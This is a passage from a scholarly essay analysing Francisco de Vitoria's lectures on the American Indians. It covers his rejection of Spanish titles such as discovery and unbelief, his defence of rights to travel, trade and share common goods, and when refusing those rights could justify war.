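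The argument leaves the rule of first occupation intact, so it protects only land that has an owner. Vitoria did not say in the lecture how to tell whether a particular tract was deserted. Someone who wanted a people's hunting grounds could accept his reasoning and still deny that hunting over land amounts to owning it. In the eighteenth century the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel judged native claims partly by a standard of civilisation. The peoples of Mexico and Peru met it, so he too condemned the Spanish conquests, but the standard gave less protection to peoples who did not farm.

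Vitoria added that although discovery gives no title by itself, it can have some effect "when conjoined with another." Lind takes this to mean that if the Indians violated the Spaniards' natural rights of travel and trade, discovery would give a European ruler a limited right to interfere with their dominium. But on Vitoria's account, anyone whose rights the Indians violated would have a grievance, whether or not he was the first European to arrive, so it is hard to see what discovery would add.

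The rest of the lecture suggests another reading. When Vitoria explains why Spain might have the American mission to itself, he says it is fair for its rulers to enjoy the fruits of discovery, because they were the first to pay for the voyages and had the luck to find the New World. Near the end, he argues that the king could fairly tax gold and silver from the Indies at a fifth or more, partly because the king had made the discovery. In both places, discovery supports the Spanish crown's claims against other Europeans or its own subjects, but transfers no land from the Indians.

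In the early seventeenth century, the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius cited Vitoria for the view that nobody can claim inhabited land by discovering it, and added that this holds even if the possessor is wicked, stupid or mistaken about God. The United States Supreme Court took a different view in *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823). Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that discovery gave a government title "against all other European governments" and the sole right to acquire the natives' land (reprinted in Tyler, 1980, *Concerning the Indians lately discovered*).

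Marshall's principle resembles Vitoria's qualification, since it settles which European power may deal with a given people. But it also restricts the natives, because an owner who may sell to only one buyer has lost some control over what he owns. Felix Cohen, the leading American authority on Indian law in the 1940s, traced that law to Vitoria through Grotius and Vattel. Lind argues that Cohen conflated several doctrines, and that the Court's doctrine was not Vitoria's. Lind seems right, since Vitoria never suggested that the arrival of one European nation limited the Indians' freedom to sell their land to another.

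### Refusing the faith

Defenders of the conquest could also say that the Indians had heard the Gospel and rejected it. Scripture promises damnation to unbelievers, and God damns people only for mortal sin. They could argue that if the French disobeyed their king, the king of Spain could force them to obey, and that God had a better claim to obedience than any king. Vitoria accepted that Christians could make war on people who mocked the crucifix or parodied the sacraments. Aquinas had taught that unbelief is a worse sin than blasphemy, so it seemed to follow that Christians could make war over unbelief too.

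Vitoria first asked whether the Indians had sinned by not believing. He held that before the Spaniards came, their ignorance of Christ was invincible, since nobody had told them of him and they had no way of finding out. Several eminent theologians disagreed, arguing that God enlightens anyone who does all he can, so a person who remains ignorant of the faith must be at fault. Adrian of Utrecht, later pope, went further and said that even the most careful inquiry could not excuse a man in mortal sin, because without repenting he had not removed the obstacle to God's help.

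Vitoria answered with the example of two men, Peter and John, unsure whether a business deal is lawful. They inquire with equal care and reach the same wrong answer. Peter is in a state of grace and John is in sin, so on Adrian's view only Peter has an excuse. Peter would then lose his excuse if he committed an unrelated sin, even though he had been just as careful about the deal. Vitoria concluded that ignorance is culpable only when a person has been negligent about the matter itself. The Indians' idolatry therefore did not make them guilty of rejecting a Gospel they had never heard. He still thought that God would damn them for idolatry and other mortal sins.

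Vitoria also held that the Indians had no duty to believe the Christian faith as soon as someone announced it to them. They did not know who the Spaniards were or whether to trust them, and Cardinal Cajetan, an Italian Dominican, had said that it was rash to believe anything about salvation on a stranger's word. If Muslims had announced their own religion at the same time and in the same way, Vitoria argued, the Indians would have had no way to tell which was true and no duty to guess. On this view, a reading of the *Requerimiento* could not create a duty to believe, because it contained a threat but no evidence.

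Vitoria held that the Indians would sin mortally if peaceful missionaries asked them to listen and they refused. If the missionaries also gave reasonable arguments, led upright lives and persisted, the Indians would have to accept the faith. Vitoria doubted that missionaries had preached this way. He had heard of no miracles in the Indies, but of "many scandals and cruel crimes", although he acknowledged that many friars and priests had worked hard and that other Spaniards had hindered them.

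Vitoria held that even if the Indians had sinned by rejecting good preaching, the Spaniards could not justly make war on them for it. Belief is an act of the will, which fear impairs, so an army could only make the Indians pretend to believe, and Vitoria called that a sacrilege. A just war also requires a previous wrong, and people who decline the Gospel have not wronged the preacher. Vitoria never directly answered the comparison with blasphemy. He may have thought that mocking Christ wrongs Christians in a way that unbelief does not, but anyone who chose to see mockery in a native ritual could still use his concession to justify war.

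### Sins against nature

Some writers agreed that unbelief did not justify war but thought that cannibalism, incest and sex between men did. They argued that Christian princes, with the pope's authority, could punish pagans for breaking natural law because anyone could show them that they were breaking it, which was not true of laws known only from revelation. Innocent IV had cited God's punishment of the people of Sodom and saw no reason why the pope, as God's vicar, could not do the same.

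Vitoria repeated that the pope had no jurisdiction over the Indians, and asked which sins his opponents meant. If they meant only "unnatural" ones, they had to explain why they left out murder, which is at least as serious. If they meant every breach of natural law, they had to include theft and fornication. But the pope could not take a Christian king's land because his subjects were thieves or fornicators, or there would be "daily changes of kingdoms". Christians were also more to blame for such sins, because they knew better.

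Vitoria also denied that natural law was always easy to prove. He thought Christians could prove the Gospel more clearly than they could prove that fornication was wrong. If proof were enough to justify force, Christians could force the Indians to accept the Gospel, which these same writers ruled out.

The argument Vitoria called convincing was a dilemma. If the Indians had no duty to accept the pope's punishment, the pope could not impose it. If they did have that duty, they also had a duty to recognise him as their lawgiver, and their refusal would itself justify war, which Vitoria's opponents denied. This works against Innocent and those who followed him, but Hostiensis accepted that refusal justified war, so he could have taken the second option without contradicting himself.

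Vitoria used the Old Testament to argue against a Spanish right to punish the Indians for their sins. Many of Israel's neighbours were idolaters, and some sacrificed their children, but the Israelites never took land for those reasons. They took it because God had specially given it to them, or because its people had attacked them or blocked their way. Vitoria was rejecting only a right to punish, and he later defended the use of force to rescue the victims of human sacrifice, without relying on papal authority.

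### The Indians' supposed choice of the Spanish king

Spaniards also claimed that the Indians had chosen the king of Spain as their ruler. On arriving, they told the Indians that the king had sent them for the Indians' good and asked them to accept him as lord, and the Indians said that they were content to do so. The *Requerimiento*, in the text that Couto and Montes D'Oca print, stated that almost all the islands to which Spaniards had read it had submitted willingly and without resistance. Under Roman law, nothing is more natural than giving effect to an owner's wish to transfer his property. Vitoria had strengthened this argument by proving that the Indians were owners, since only an owner can give his property away.

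Vitoria answered that fear and ignorance invalidate a choice, and that both had affected the Indians' choice. They did not know what they were doing, and may not even have understood what the Spaniards wanted. The Spaniards who asked for their consent were armed and faced "an unwarlike and timid crowd". A person who says yes to an armed stranger may only be trying to survive, so his answer is poor evidence of what he wants.

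The choice would still have been defective if everyone had understood it and nobody had carried a weapon. The Indians already had lawful rulers, so the people could not take a new lord without good reason, because this would wrong the old one. Nor could the rulers install a new prince without the people's assent. Pagden explains that for Vitoria and his followers the choice of ruler belongs to the commonwealth. A chief therefore could not hand his people to Charles V on his own, and Spaniards could not rely on the submission of a crowd acting without its chief.

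These objections concern how the Spaniards had obtained consent, and they do not rule out a valid transfer. Vitoria later included a free and informed choice by rulers and people among the lawful titles.

### A gift from God, and the titles that remained

The last claim was that God had condemned the Indians for their abominations and delivered them to the Spaniards, as he had once delivered the Canaanites to Israel. Vitoria said he did not know who held this view and was reluctant to discuss it at length. He accepted that God had given Israel land in this way, but argued that a prophecy that contradicted the ordinary law and the rules of Scripture needed miracles to confirm it, and nobody had produced any. Even if God had intended to destroy the Indians, the men who did it would have been guilty, just as the kings of Babylon were guilty when they carried out God's plan by taking the Israelites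 captive. Vitoria also wished that, unbelief aside, certain Christians were no worse in their morals than the Indians.

Vitoria warned that if Spain had no better titles than these, its princes had poor prospects of salvation. Each title except consent would have given the Spaniards some authority over the Indians, or some right to their land, even if the Indians had not wronged them. The charges of unbelief and unnatural sin concerned the Indians' conduct, but only someone with authority over the Indians could punish it, and neither the pope nor the emperor had that authority.

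Pagden observes that a valid title would have to arise after the Spaniards reached America. It had to come from natural law or the law of nations, because Castilian law did not bind the Indians and Scripture did not mention America. Natural law and the law of nations bound the Indians as well as the Spaniards, and gave the Indians duties towards strangers who came in peace. Spanish travellers needed no authority over the Indians to complain that the Indians had wronged them.

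## The right to travel, trade and share what is common

Vitoria called his first lawful title "natural society and communication". Añaños Meza (2012), in *El título de “sociedad y comunicación natural” de Francisco de Vitoria*, derives "communication" from the Latin *communicare*, to share or put in common, and observes that in the lecture it concerns people's access to goods, though modern readers can easily take it to mean contact or conversation. Vitoria did not define the title or cite a source for it, although he had carefully cited sources for the titles he rejected. In her later study of common goods, Añaños Meza suggests that he drew on Cicero's *On Duties*. Cicero wrote that all human beings form one society, and that even after dividing up the earth they owe strangers whatever they can give without loss. His examples were running water, a light from one's fire and honest advice,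 which all help the person who receives them.

Vitoria held that the Indians had to let Spaniards enter their lands, trade and look for gold, because this would not harm the Indians. His argument has the same form as the argument for letting someone take a light from your fire, though he asked the Indians for much more.

### Four rights and their conditions

Vitoria argues that Spaniards may travel to the Indians' lands and stay there, provided they do the natives no harm. They may also trade, importing goods the Indians lack and exporting gold, silver and whatever else the Indians have in plenty, as long as this does not harm the country. Where the Indians treat something as open to both natives and foreigners, Spaniards may share in it on the same terms as other foreigners, as long as the natives are not harmed. Children born in the Indies to Spaniards who have settled there may claim citizenship.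 So may anyone who settles by marriage, or by some other route open to foreigners, if he accepts a citizen's burdens along with the privileges.

Each right puts a duty on the Indians not to obstruct it. Obstruction would be a wrong, and for Vitoria a wrong could justify war. But the rights themselves transfer no land or authority. A Spaniard who used all four would live as a guest under an Indian ruler, trade in the ruler's markets, and eventually have children who were the ruler's subjects.

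### Fourteen arguments for the right to travel

Vitoria gave fourteen arguments for the right to travel and stay. Two of them appeal to common ownership. In one, he argues that anyone could go wherever he liked when the world began and everything was common, and that peoples never meant to give up this freedom when they divided the earth. In the days of Noah, he says, it would have been inhumane to keep travellers out. In the other, he cites a rule from the *Institutes* that running water, the sea, rivers and harbours are common to all, so that ships from anywhere may moor.

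Three more of Vitoria's arguments concern how peoples treat visitors. The first is that all nations think it inhumane to treat a stranger badly without some special cause. The second is that the French may not stop Spaniards from travelling or even living in France if they do no harm, and the Spaniards may not stop the French, so the Indians may not stop the Spaniards either. The third is that the Indians admit all other barbarians, and would therefore wrong the Spaniards by excluding only them.

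Vitoria then argues that whatever is neither forbidden nor harmful to others is lawful, and he assumes ("so we suppose") that the Spaniards' travel harms nobody. He says that natural and divine law permit it, and that a human law taking the right away without cause would be too unreasonable to count as law. He adds that if the Spaniards are the Indians' subjects, the Indians ought to treat them well, and if they are not, the Indians have no power to keep them away. This last argument is poor, since a farmer can keep a stranger off his field without being the stranger's lord.

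Vitoria compares excluding foreigners to punishment and to war. He argues that banishment is one of the gravest punishments, so nobody may inflict it on people who have done nothing wrong. He also argues that keeping people out of a city as enemies, or expelling those already there, is an act of war, and that the Indians have no just cause for war against harmless visitors.

The remaining four come from Scripture and poetry. In Virgil's *Aeneid*, shipwrecked Trojans ask what country is so barbarous that it drives them from its shore, though the example is weakened by the fact that they go on to fight for a kingdom in Italy. Ecclesiasticus says that every animal loves its kind, from which Vitoria infers that friendship among human beings is natural. Christ will condemn people who did not take in the stranger, and since he will judge everyone, the duty must be one that everyone can know. The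 parable of the Good Samaritan makes every man a neighbour. Vitoria mostly uses these texts as evidence of natural law, which in his view bound the Indians even though they had never heard of the texts.

The argument from common ownership is the most important, because it explains how the Indians could be true owners and still have to admit strangers. Vitoria had taught that private and national property arose by human agreement. An owner's rights therefore depend on what people gave up in that agreement. If nobody had any reason to give up harmless travel, ownership of a country never included a right to forbid it. Dumitru (2026) reads him this way in *Ceuta Summit*, a sympathetic essay on migration. On her account, Vitoria took the Indians' sovereignty seriously but did not think any people's sovereignty included a right to keep out the innocent.

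No record of the agreement exists, so Vitoria has to infer what people intended from what it would have been reasonable to intend. They would plausibly have kept the right to cross a neighbour's land or drink from his river. A right to settle there permanently is less plausible, because a settler takes up ground, pasture and water that the owners might want. According to Añaños Meza, Vitoria taught in his course at Salamanca that the old common ownership survived in two kinds of case. People could hunt, fish and gather wood unless there was a good reason to restrict them, and a person in danger of death could take what he needed from someone with plenty. The second case would have covered few of the Spaniards who sailed to Peru, because few were in danger of death at home. Dumitru quotes Augustine's view that the refusal of "innocent passage" could justify a war, but the Israelites Augustine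 was discussing had asked only to pass through. The argument is therefore convincing for roads and harbours, but less so for permanent residence.

The comparisons with banishment and war help to fill the gap, but only for people who have already arrived. If an Indian town expelled a Spaniard who had lived there peacefully for ten years, he would lose his home, and Vitoria could fairly call that a punishment. But a stranger whom the town turns away at the harbour loses only what he hoped to find there. A town might also turn away all strangers without regarding any of them as an enemy, so Vitoria's phrase about keeping people out "as being enemies" does not describe every refusal.

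Vitoria's claim that the Indians admitted everyone else would be a strong argument if it were true, because it would show that they discriminated against Spaniards, but he gives no evidence for it. Later in the lecture he mentions a war between the Tlaxcalans and the Mexicans, who are unlikely to have admitted each other freely while they were fighting.

### The right to trade

Vitoria derived the right to trade largely from the right to travel. He said that the law of nations allows foreigners to trade if they do the citizens no harm. Since divine law permits trade, he argued, a human law against it would be unreasonable. He also held that an Indian ruler has a natural duty to love the Spaniards, and so may not prevent them without cause from making a profit that does his people no harm. He cited the proverb that nobody should do to another what he would not want done to himself.

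Under this right, neither native nor Spanish princes may forbid their subjects to trade with the other people, although Vitoria later allows the pope to reserve trade with the Indians for Spain. He treats commerce across borders as something private people may do unless their rulers have a reason to stop it.

Sison and Redín (2021), in *Francisco de Vitoria on the Right to Free Trade and Justice*, stress that such trade requires the consent of both parties. People trade because it would be wrong to take another's goods by force, or without giving something of equal value. On this view, a Spaniard had a right to make an offer and an Indian could refuse to sell his gold, but the Indian's ruler could not refuse on his behalf.

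Vitoria does not discuss a people whose ruler and subjects all agree to have nothing to do with foreign merchants. The right to trade, as Sison and Redín describe it, would seem not to apply there, because no ruler would be stopping a willing seller. But Vitoria also says that it is against natural law for one man to cut himself off from another without good reason. He would probably have said that even a unanimous people needed a reason to refuse trade, which would make the right considerably stronger than a freedom to make offers.

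Vitoria's example of France suggests what a good reason would be. He says Spain would offend against justice and charity if it kept French merchants out "not for the good of Spain" but to stop them sharing in some advantage. This implies that Spain could keep them out for its own good. An Indian ruler could then presumably do the same for his people, for example by banning a trade that was ruining their craftsmen. Sison and Redín read the right more strictly, presenting Vitoria as an opponent of protectionist policies and holding that anyone who restricts trade must justify it. They are right that he expected a reason, but he does not say in the passage that it had to be especially strong.

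In the lecture, Vitoria does not say how much the Spaniards should pay. Sison and Redín find an answer in his other teaching, where the just price is the one that buyers and sellers commonly agree on in a market without force, fraud or ignorance. Gold is worth less where it is plentiful, so a low price in Mexico was not in itself unjust. Vitoria also allowed merchants a profit for carrying goods to where they were scarce. But an Indian who sold gold to armed men, without knowing what it would buy in Seville, was not trading under the conditions that made a price just. Sison and Redín accept that people often exploit differences in power, but they blame the misuse of freedom rather than trade itself.

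### Gold, pearls and citizenship

Vitoria gave two arguments for the right to share in common things, and they lead to different results. Under the first, if the Indians let other foreigners dig for gold on the community's land or fish for pearls, they must let Spaniards do so too. This rule requires equal treatment, so the Indians could satisfy it by letting no foreigners do either.

The other argument is first occupation. Vitoria had rejected it as a title to the Indies because they already had owners, but he now applies it to things there that have no owner. If nobody has yet appropriated the gold in the earth, the pearls in the sea or the contents of a river, they belong to whoever takes them first, as fish do. This argument would hold even if the Indians kept out all foreigners.

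A people can own its country without owning every fish in its rivers. Gold is a harder case because it lies in ground that belonged to the Indians. Vitoria had argued that they had dominium publicly as well as privately. A community that owns a valley may well own the ore beneath it, even if nobody has dug it up, and Vitoria does not explain why its ownership should stop at the surface.

Añaños Meza asks how Spaniards could have any share in the Indians' fields if the Indians' ownership was exclusive. She answers that, for Vitoria, some common ownership survived the division of the earth. On her reading, Spaniards could use inhabited land alongside its owners without acquiring it, and could keep the gold they found there if the Indians were not working it.

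That would give the Spaniards a great deal, but parts of the text support a narrower right. When Vitoria mentions digging on the community's land, he assumes that the Indians already let other foreigners do it. Near the end of the lecture he refers to goods that "the natives treat as ownerless" or leave to anyone who wants them. In these passages the Indians' own practice determines what is open to strangers, so they could close a goldfield by treating it as theirs. His sentence about first occupation is less favourable to them, because he asks whether the *law of nations* has assigned the thing to anyone. A Spaniard could cite it to claim that unmined gold was free to take, whatever the local people thought.

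Vitoria based his argument about citizenship on a rule in Justinian's *Code* that a person is a citizen of the state where he was born. He thought that human beings naturally live in political communities and that a child born in one state was not a citizen of any other, so an Indian state that refused citizenship to a child born there would leave him without a country. This assumes that the child of two Castilians could not inherit their citizenship. The argument also implies that conquerors' children born in an Indian state would have owed taxes and obedience to an Indian lord, which few conquerors wanted.

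### A law for those who object

Vitoria also had to explain why the law of nations bound people who had never agreed to it. Where a rule did not follow from natural law, he relied on majority consent. He supposed that, soon after the Creation or the Flood, most of mankind had decided that ambassadors should be inviolable, the sea common and prisoners of war enslaved. If they also thought it desirable not to drive strangers out, that rule would have the force of law "even though the rest of mankind objected thereto."

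Osborne (2017), in *Francisco de Vitoria on the Law of Nations and the Natural Partnership*, connects this with Vitoria's earlier lecture on civil power. Vitoria said there that the whole world is in a sense one commonwealth, which can make laws that are just and suitable for everyone, and that no kingdom may ignore them. This idea helps reconcile the law of nations with his argument against the emperor that a law binds only the lawmaker's subjects. If mankind as a whole makes the law of nations, the Indians belong to the community that makes it, and it can bind them without making them subjects of Charles V.

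Aquinas had defined law as a rule of reason for the common good, made and announced by whoever has care of the community. Osborne concedes that Vitoria never makes clear how the whole world could make or announce a law. He thinks Vitoria followed Roman and medieval lawyers in treating a long-standing custom as a sign of consent. But Vitoria had no way of knowing what most of mankind practised, and he had made no survey of Indian customs. Nor were the Indians like citizens who lose a vote, since those citizens took part and may win the next one. Vitoria could reply that the Indians' ancestors took part in a decision made after the Flood, but he mentions that decision only conditionally and offers no evidence that it happened.

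Vitoria's example of enslaving prisoners shows another danger, that a majority can agree on something cruel. Sison and Redín treat the same example as evidence that the law of nations can improve, since victors had once killed their prisoners. But a law that changes with custom can also lose a rule. Dumitru points out that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone a right to leave any country and to return to their own, but no general right to enter another. If majority agreement were the test, Vitoria's right to travel and settle would no longer exist. Dumitru says that for Vitoria the law of nations never rested on the consent of states alone. If so, the appeal to the majority adds little, and the right to travel depends on Vitoria's arguments from natural law.

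### France, Spain and the Indies

The comparison with France gives the Indians the same standing as a Christian kingdom, which many of Vitoria's contemporaries would have denied them. Sison and Redín emphasize this and describe each people in Vitoria's world as the legal equal of every other. The Indians would owe the Spaniards only what the French did, and could exclude them for the same reasons.

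But France and Spain were neighbours of similar strength, and each had long experience of the other. France could safely admit a Spanish merchant because it could expel him if he misbehaved and defend itself if his king objected. A chief on Hispaniola who let a shipload of armed Spaniards come ashore could not count on being able to do either. The condition that visitors do no harm protects a host who is strong enough to act if they break it. A weaker host may have to refuse them before they land, when they have done nothing wrong.

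Vitoria recognised part of the problem. He says that the Indians might "very excusably" fear men who were armed, strangely dressed and much more powerful than themselves, and that they would still be innocent if they attacked out of fear. Glanville (2020), in *Hypocritical Inhospitality*, takes this as evidence that Vitoria doubted whether the Indians had broken their duty of hospitality at all. The passage is the best reply to the charge that he ignored the inequality between the two sides.

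It does not answer the objection completely, because Vitoria treats the Indians' fear as an excusable mistake. In his account, the Spaniards are in the right and the Indians are invincibly ignorant of it. But after the massacre at Cajamarca, an Andean ruler had good reason to fear Spaniards. Vitoria never says that a reasonable fear would give the Indians a right to keep the Spaniards out. Glanville reports that Samuel Pufendorf, a German jurist of the late seventeenth century, did hold that a state could refuse to admit people it had reasonable grounds to fear.

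### Who decides what counts as harm

Vitoria attaches conditions to the rights nearly every time he states them, and Osborne concludes that he did not mean them to be unlimited. Vitoria does not define harm, but his argument from harmlessness excludes anything "hurtful to others in some other way", so the exclusion seems to cover unintended damage. On this reading, the smallpox that reached the Caribbean in 1518 would have been a reason to turn ships away, even though the sailors who carried it had committed no offence.

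The number of arrivals raises a similar difficulty. Dumitru wrote her essay after tens of thousands of people crossed from Morocco into Ceuta, a small Spanish territory in North Africa, in July 2026. She defends Vitoria's view that only harm can justify exclusion, but imagines the Spanish prime minister replying that individually harmless people may do harm together if too many arrive in a small place. Vitoria doesn't consider this. His examples are guests, travellers and merchants, whereas Lester (2018), in *Early International Law and the Foreigner*, puts the number of emigrants from the Iberian Peninsula to the Indies at 250,000 to 300,000.

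Lester also objects that Vitoria simply assumed that the Spaniards' travel was harmless. Vitoria did assume this, and his words "so we suppose" show that he knew it. A defender can answer that he was working out what would follow *if* the Spaniards came in peace, and that he had opened the lecture with reports of massacres. This is a fair account of his logic, but most of his arguments for the right to travel fail without the assumption, and he does not test it against those reports.

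Somebody also had to judge whether the visitors were harmless. Vitoria had already denied that the emperor or the pope had authority over the Indians, and he named no other judge. Osborne explains that, where no higher authority exists, a ruler with a grievance has to act as both party and judge. He calls this dangerous, but sees no alternative in Vitoria's time or now.

Vitoria puts some of the burden of proof on the visitors. Before the Spaniards treat a refusal as a wrong, they have to reason with the Indians and show them, with more than words, that they come as peaceful guests. Sison and Redín put the burden on the host, who must give a reason for any restriction. Vitoria's text supports both demands, and they are compatible as long as each side believes the other. But Vitoria doesn't say whose judgment should count when the host distrusts the visitors' assurances and the visitors find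 the host's reasons weak.

### A right for people with ships

Vitoria based the right on what all human beings share, so it should belong to the Indians too. By that reasoning, an Indian merchant who reached Seville could have stayed, traded, and raised children who were citizens of Castile. Vitoria had already asked his audience to imagine the Indians discovering Spain, and he held Spanish princes to the same rule about trade as Indian ones. But no Indian people had ships that could cross the Atlantic, so in practice only Europeans could use the right to travel between the two continents.

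Sison and Redín's emphasis on mutual benefit suggests the reply that people can gain from a trading right without leaving home, because merchants bring goods to them. This is reasonable for trade, but it does not extend to unclaimed gold and pearls. A Spaniard who buys gold has to pay its owner, but one who takes it from a river as first occupant owes the Indians nothing. The Indians had the same right to the gold, but this gave them nothing new, since they had lived beside it for centuries and could already take it.

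Lester doubts that Vitoria meant the right to travel to apply to everyone. Spain had expelled its Jews in 1492, and it also persecuted and expelled Muslims and Roma. She says Vitoria himself was descended from Jewish converts. He argued that nobody may banish the innocent, but he did not apply the argument to these groups. Lester concludes that his "foreigner" was a privileged European whose travels served the empire. Glanville makes a similar criticism of European states and their former settler colonies, which once demanded hospitality from weaker peoples and now refuse it to refugees.

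Vitoria's silence is good evidence of whose travel he was thinking about. But his premises are broader than the use he made of them, so his silence doesn't show that the right was only for Europeans. If every man is a neighbour, and banishment is a punishment that requires guilt, then Spain needed to show what the people it expelled had done wrong. Its rulers would probably have said that these people endangered the faith of Christians. An Indian ruler could have said much the same about Spanish missionaries and his own people's religion, but Vitoria would not have accepted that as a reason to keep the missionaries out.

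Vitoria thought that Spaniards could use these rights without conquering or ruling anyone, as long as native rulers let merchants come and go in peace. At the end of the lecture he considers the objection that, if Spain had no title to the Indies, it would have to give up travelling and trading there. He answers that the Spaniards could still get what they wanted by barter, and that the Portuguese made large profits from trading with similar peoples without conquering them. He does not mention that the Portuguese trade in Africa included slaves.

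## How refusal of these rights could lead to war and loss of lands

Vitoria held that an Indian ruler wronged the Spaniards if he denied them a right they held under the law of nations, and that such a wrong could justify war. Through that war, Spain might take ownership of the ruler's goods, hold his towns and replace him, but several other things had to happen first.

Suppose forty Castilian merchants, armed with swords and crossbows, land near a town on the Mexican coast. The town has its own ruler and laws, and its market is open to traders from other peoples. The merchants want to trade cloth for gold. On their second morning, the ruler closes the market to them.

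### From a closed market to a new ruler

Vitoria requires the merchants to try persuasion first, by conduct as well as words. They might leave their weapons on the ship, or offer to trade on the beach. If the ruler then reopens the market, the dispute is over and Spain has acquired nothing.

Suppose instead that he sends men to drive the merchants into the sea. The merchants may defend themselves, because anyone may meet force with force. They may also build a fort if they cannot otherwise be safe. The fort will stand on the town's land, so the town loses the use of that ground, though not yet its ownership.

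The next step is a war to avenge the wrong, and for that the merchants need their king's authority. Vitoria explains why in his companion lecture of June 1539, *On the Indians, or on the Law of War*. A private person may defend himself and his goods while the danger lasts, but he may not punish his attacker afterwards, or even take back stolen property once some time has passed. Those powers belong to a "perfect" community, one complete in itself with its own laws, council and magistrates, and to the prince who acts for it. Castile and Venice are such communities, but the Duke of Alba's lands are not, because they are part of Castile. A captain who marched on the town without royal authority would usually be acting unlawfully, even if its ruler had wronged him. Vitoria lets a private person attack first when he has no other way to protect himself, though, and a captain months away from the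 king could easily stretch that exception.

Vitoria holds that if the Spaniards have tried everything else and still cannot be safe, they may seize the Indians' cities and subject them. He argues from Augustine's statement that peace and safety are the aim of war. If a war is lawful, so is whatever is necessary to achieve its aim.

Besides danger, the last step requires that the Spaniards have used all diligence, in word and deed, to show that they mean no harm, and that the Indians are still doing their best to destroy them. Spain may then make war on the Indians "no longer as on innocent folk" but as on enemies who have broken faith. It may take their goods, take them captive, depose their lords and appoint new ones, in proportion to the wrongs they have done. Vitoria reasons that Christians who behaved this way would suffer the same treatment, and that the Indians should not be better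 off merely because they are unbelievers.

Carl Schmitt, a German jurist writing in 1951, reduced Vitoria's argument to the claim that the Spaniards could annex Indian lands if the Indians resisted free commerce and the free preaching of Christianity. In his introduction to Beneyto and Corti Varela's *At the Origins of Modernity* (2017), Pagden calls that claim "simply false". Schmitt certainly left out most of the conditions, and a ruler does not lose his country merely by closing his market. But Pagden's dismissal goes too far. Vitoria describes the right of natural society as the first title that Spaniards might have for seizing "the provinces and sovereignty of the natives", so the process could end in annexation.

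Vitoria also lets the Spaniards go to war against a town that has used no force. The refusal is already a wrong, so they may fight if war is necessary to preserve their rights. Suppose the ruler harms nobody and listens politely to every offer, but keeps the market shut. By the reasoning of the first lecture, the king of Spain has a cause for war. The second lecture makes it doubtful that this cause would be enough.

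### Whether a closed market justifies a war

Vitoria began the second lecture by remarking that the law of war seemed to offer the best defence of Spain's seizure of the Indies, but he then made that law quite strict. He repeated that only a wrong received, not a difference of religion, can justify starting a war. A prince's glory or profit is not a just cause, and neither is the wish to enlarge an empire, because both sides could have that wish and both would then be innocent people whom nobody may kill. Vitoria's main argument is that a prince has no more authority over foreigners than over his own subjects, and he may not turn his sword on subjects who have done nothing wrong.

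The wrong must also have happened already. *Ius in bello podľa Francisca de Vitoriu* (Vyšný, 2025), a Slovak study of Vitoria's rules for fighting a just war, stresses that Vitoria did not accept the mere threat of a future wrong as a cause for war. Spain therefore could not justly attack the town on the grounds that its ruler seemed likely to close the market next year.

Vitoria concludes that a prince may not make war on foreigners over slight injuries, because war brings slaughter, fire and devastation, and a state does not execute or banish its own citizens for every offence. By this standard, merchants who lose a season's trade at one town have suffered a fairly slight injury.

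Vitoria does not say how serious a wrong it is to refuse trade. Vyšný finds no general definition of a wrong in Vitoria's theory. The examples Vyšný draws from it are killing, wounding, kidnapping or robbing another state's people, seizing its territory and threatening it with force. They do not include closing a market. However, Tragbar (2025), in *Francisco De Vitoria's Jus Post Bellum And The Principle Of Punitive Justice*, takes Vitoria to mean that denying hospitality could already justify some use of force, which is closer to the first lecture. The two lectures are consistent if a refusal is the kind of wrong that can justify war but is usually too small to do so unless violence comes with it. Vitoria never draws that conclusion, though, and a royal lawyer could have answered that the injury was no longer small when a whole kingdom refused all trade.

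Even a prince whose right is certain may have to give it up. Vitoria gives the example of a king of France who has a right to retake Milan but could do so only by bringing intolerable suffering on both France and Milan. That war would be unjust, because it ought to benefit at least one of them. By the same reasoning, if Spain could reopen a market only by burning the town, it ought to leave the market closed.

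A prince must also examine the causes of the war with great care, since believing his cause is good is not always enough. Vitoria observes that princes nearly always think themselves in the right. If that sufficed, many wars would be just on both sides, and even Turks could justly attack Christians. The prince must consult wise men who speak freely and without anger or greed. He must also listen to those who oppose the war on grounds of equity, presumably including the ruler of the town.

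Vitoria says that a king cannot examine the cause of a war alone. His councillors must examine it too, and they share the guilt if their neglect lets an unjust war begin. Ordinary soldiers may rely on their superiors' judgment, because they could not stop the war even if they saw that it was wrong. But a soldier who is convinced that the war is unjust must refuse to fight, even if the king orders him to, and ignorance does not excuse him when the injustice is plain enough. In the invented case, the council would need to know whether other foreigners were still trading in the town, how the merchants had behaved on their first day, and what reason the ruler gave for closing the market.

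### Fighting out of fear

Suppose the ruler closed the market because he had heard what men with such weapons did to a town further down the coast. His people then attack the merchants, hoping to drive them away or kill them. Vitoria counts such frightened attackers as innocent, so the Spaniards may only defend themselves, doing as little damage to the Indians as possible. Once they have won and are safe, they may not kill the defeated, plunder them or seize their cities. The merchants could hold off the attack and sail away with their cloth, but they could not take gold to make up for the lost trade.

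Vitoria had to explain how the Spaniards could be right to defend themselves against people who were not doing wrong. He answered that a war can be just on both sides when one side is in the right and the other is invincibly ignorant. His example was Burgundy, which the French held and Charles V claimed. Vitoria was certain that Charles had a right to it, but he thought the French honestly believed it was theirs. Charles could therefore make war to regain Burgundy, and the French could fight to keep it.

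The war can be just for both sides, but in different senses. In the second lecture, Vitoria says that it is just in itself on the side that is in the right, while good faith excuses the other side from sin. Both sides can be just only if there is ignorance, because it is unlawful to fight against a right that is certain. The distinction matters most after the fighting, since a victor may punish the guilty but not people who made an honest mistake.

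Vitoria used Burgundy again in the second lecture, but this time he supposed that the title was doubtful. In that case the emperor may not attack, because the party in possession has the better position and no judge would evict him. A prince who judges his own cause should not do what a judge would refuse to do. The possessor must examine his own title and give the other side a quiet hearing, but he may stay if a reasonable doubt remains.

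This rule would have given the Indians more protection than the excuse of fear. The townspeople possess their market, so if it is doubtful whether they had good reason to close it, Spain should not force it open. This protection does not depend on calling them ignorant. Vitoria did not extend the rule to them, perhaps because he was discussing disputes over land rather than over refusals. He explained the Indians' fear partly by calling them timid by nature and "dull and stupid", which is hard to reconcile with his earlier proof that they reasoned and governed themselves.

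Another weakness in the excuse of fear is that Vitoria doesn't say how long it lasts. He accepts that the Indians may remain afraid however much the Spaniards want to reassure them, but he also says they are no longer innocent if they persist in their hostility after the Spaniards have done everything possible. A captain in the fort would have trouble telling frightened people from guilty ones, since in both cases the market is shut and the attacks continue. The only difference is the townspeople's state of mind, which Vitoria offers no way of testing.

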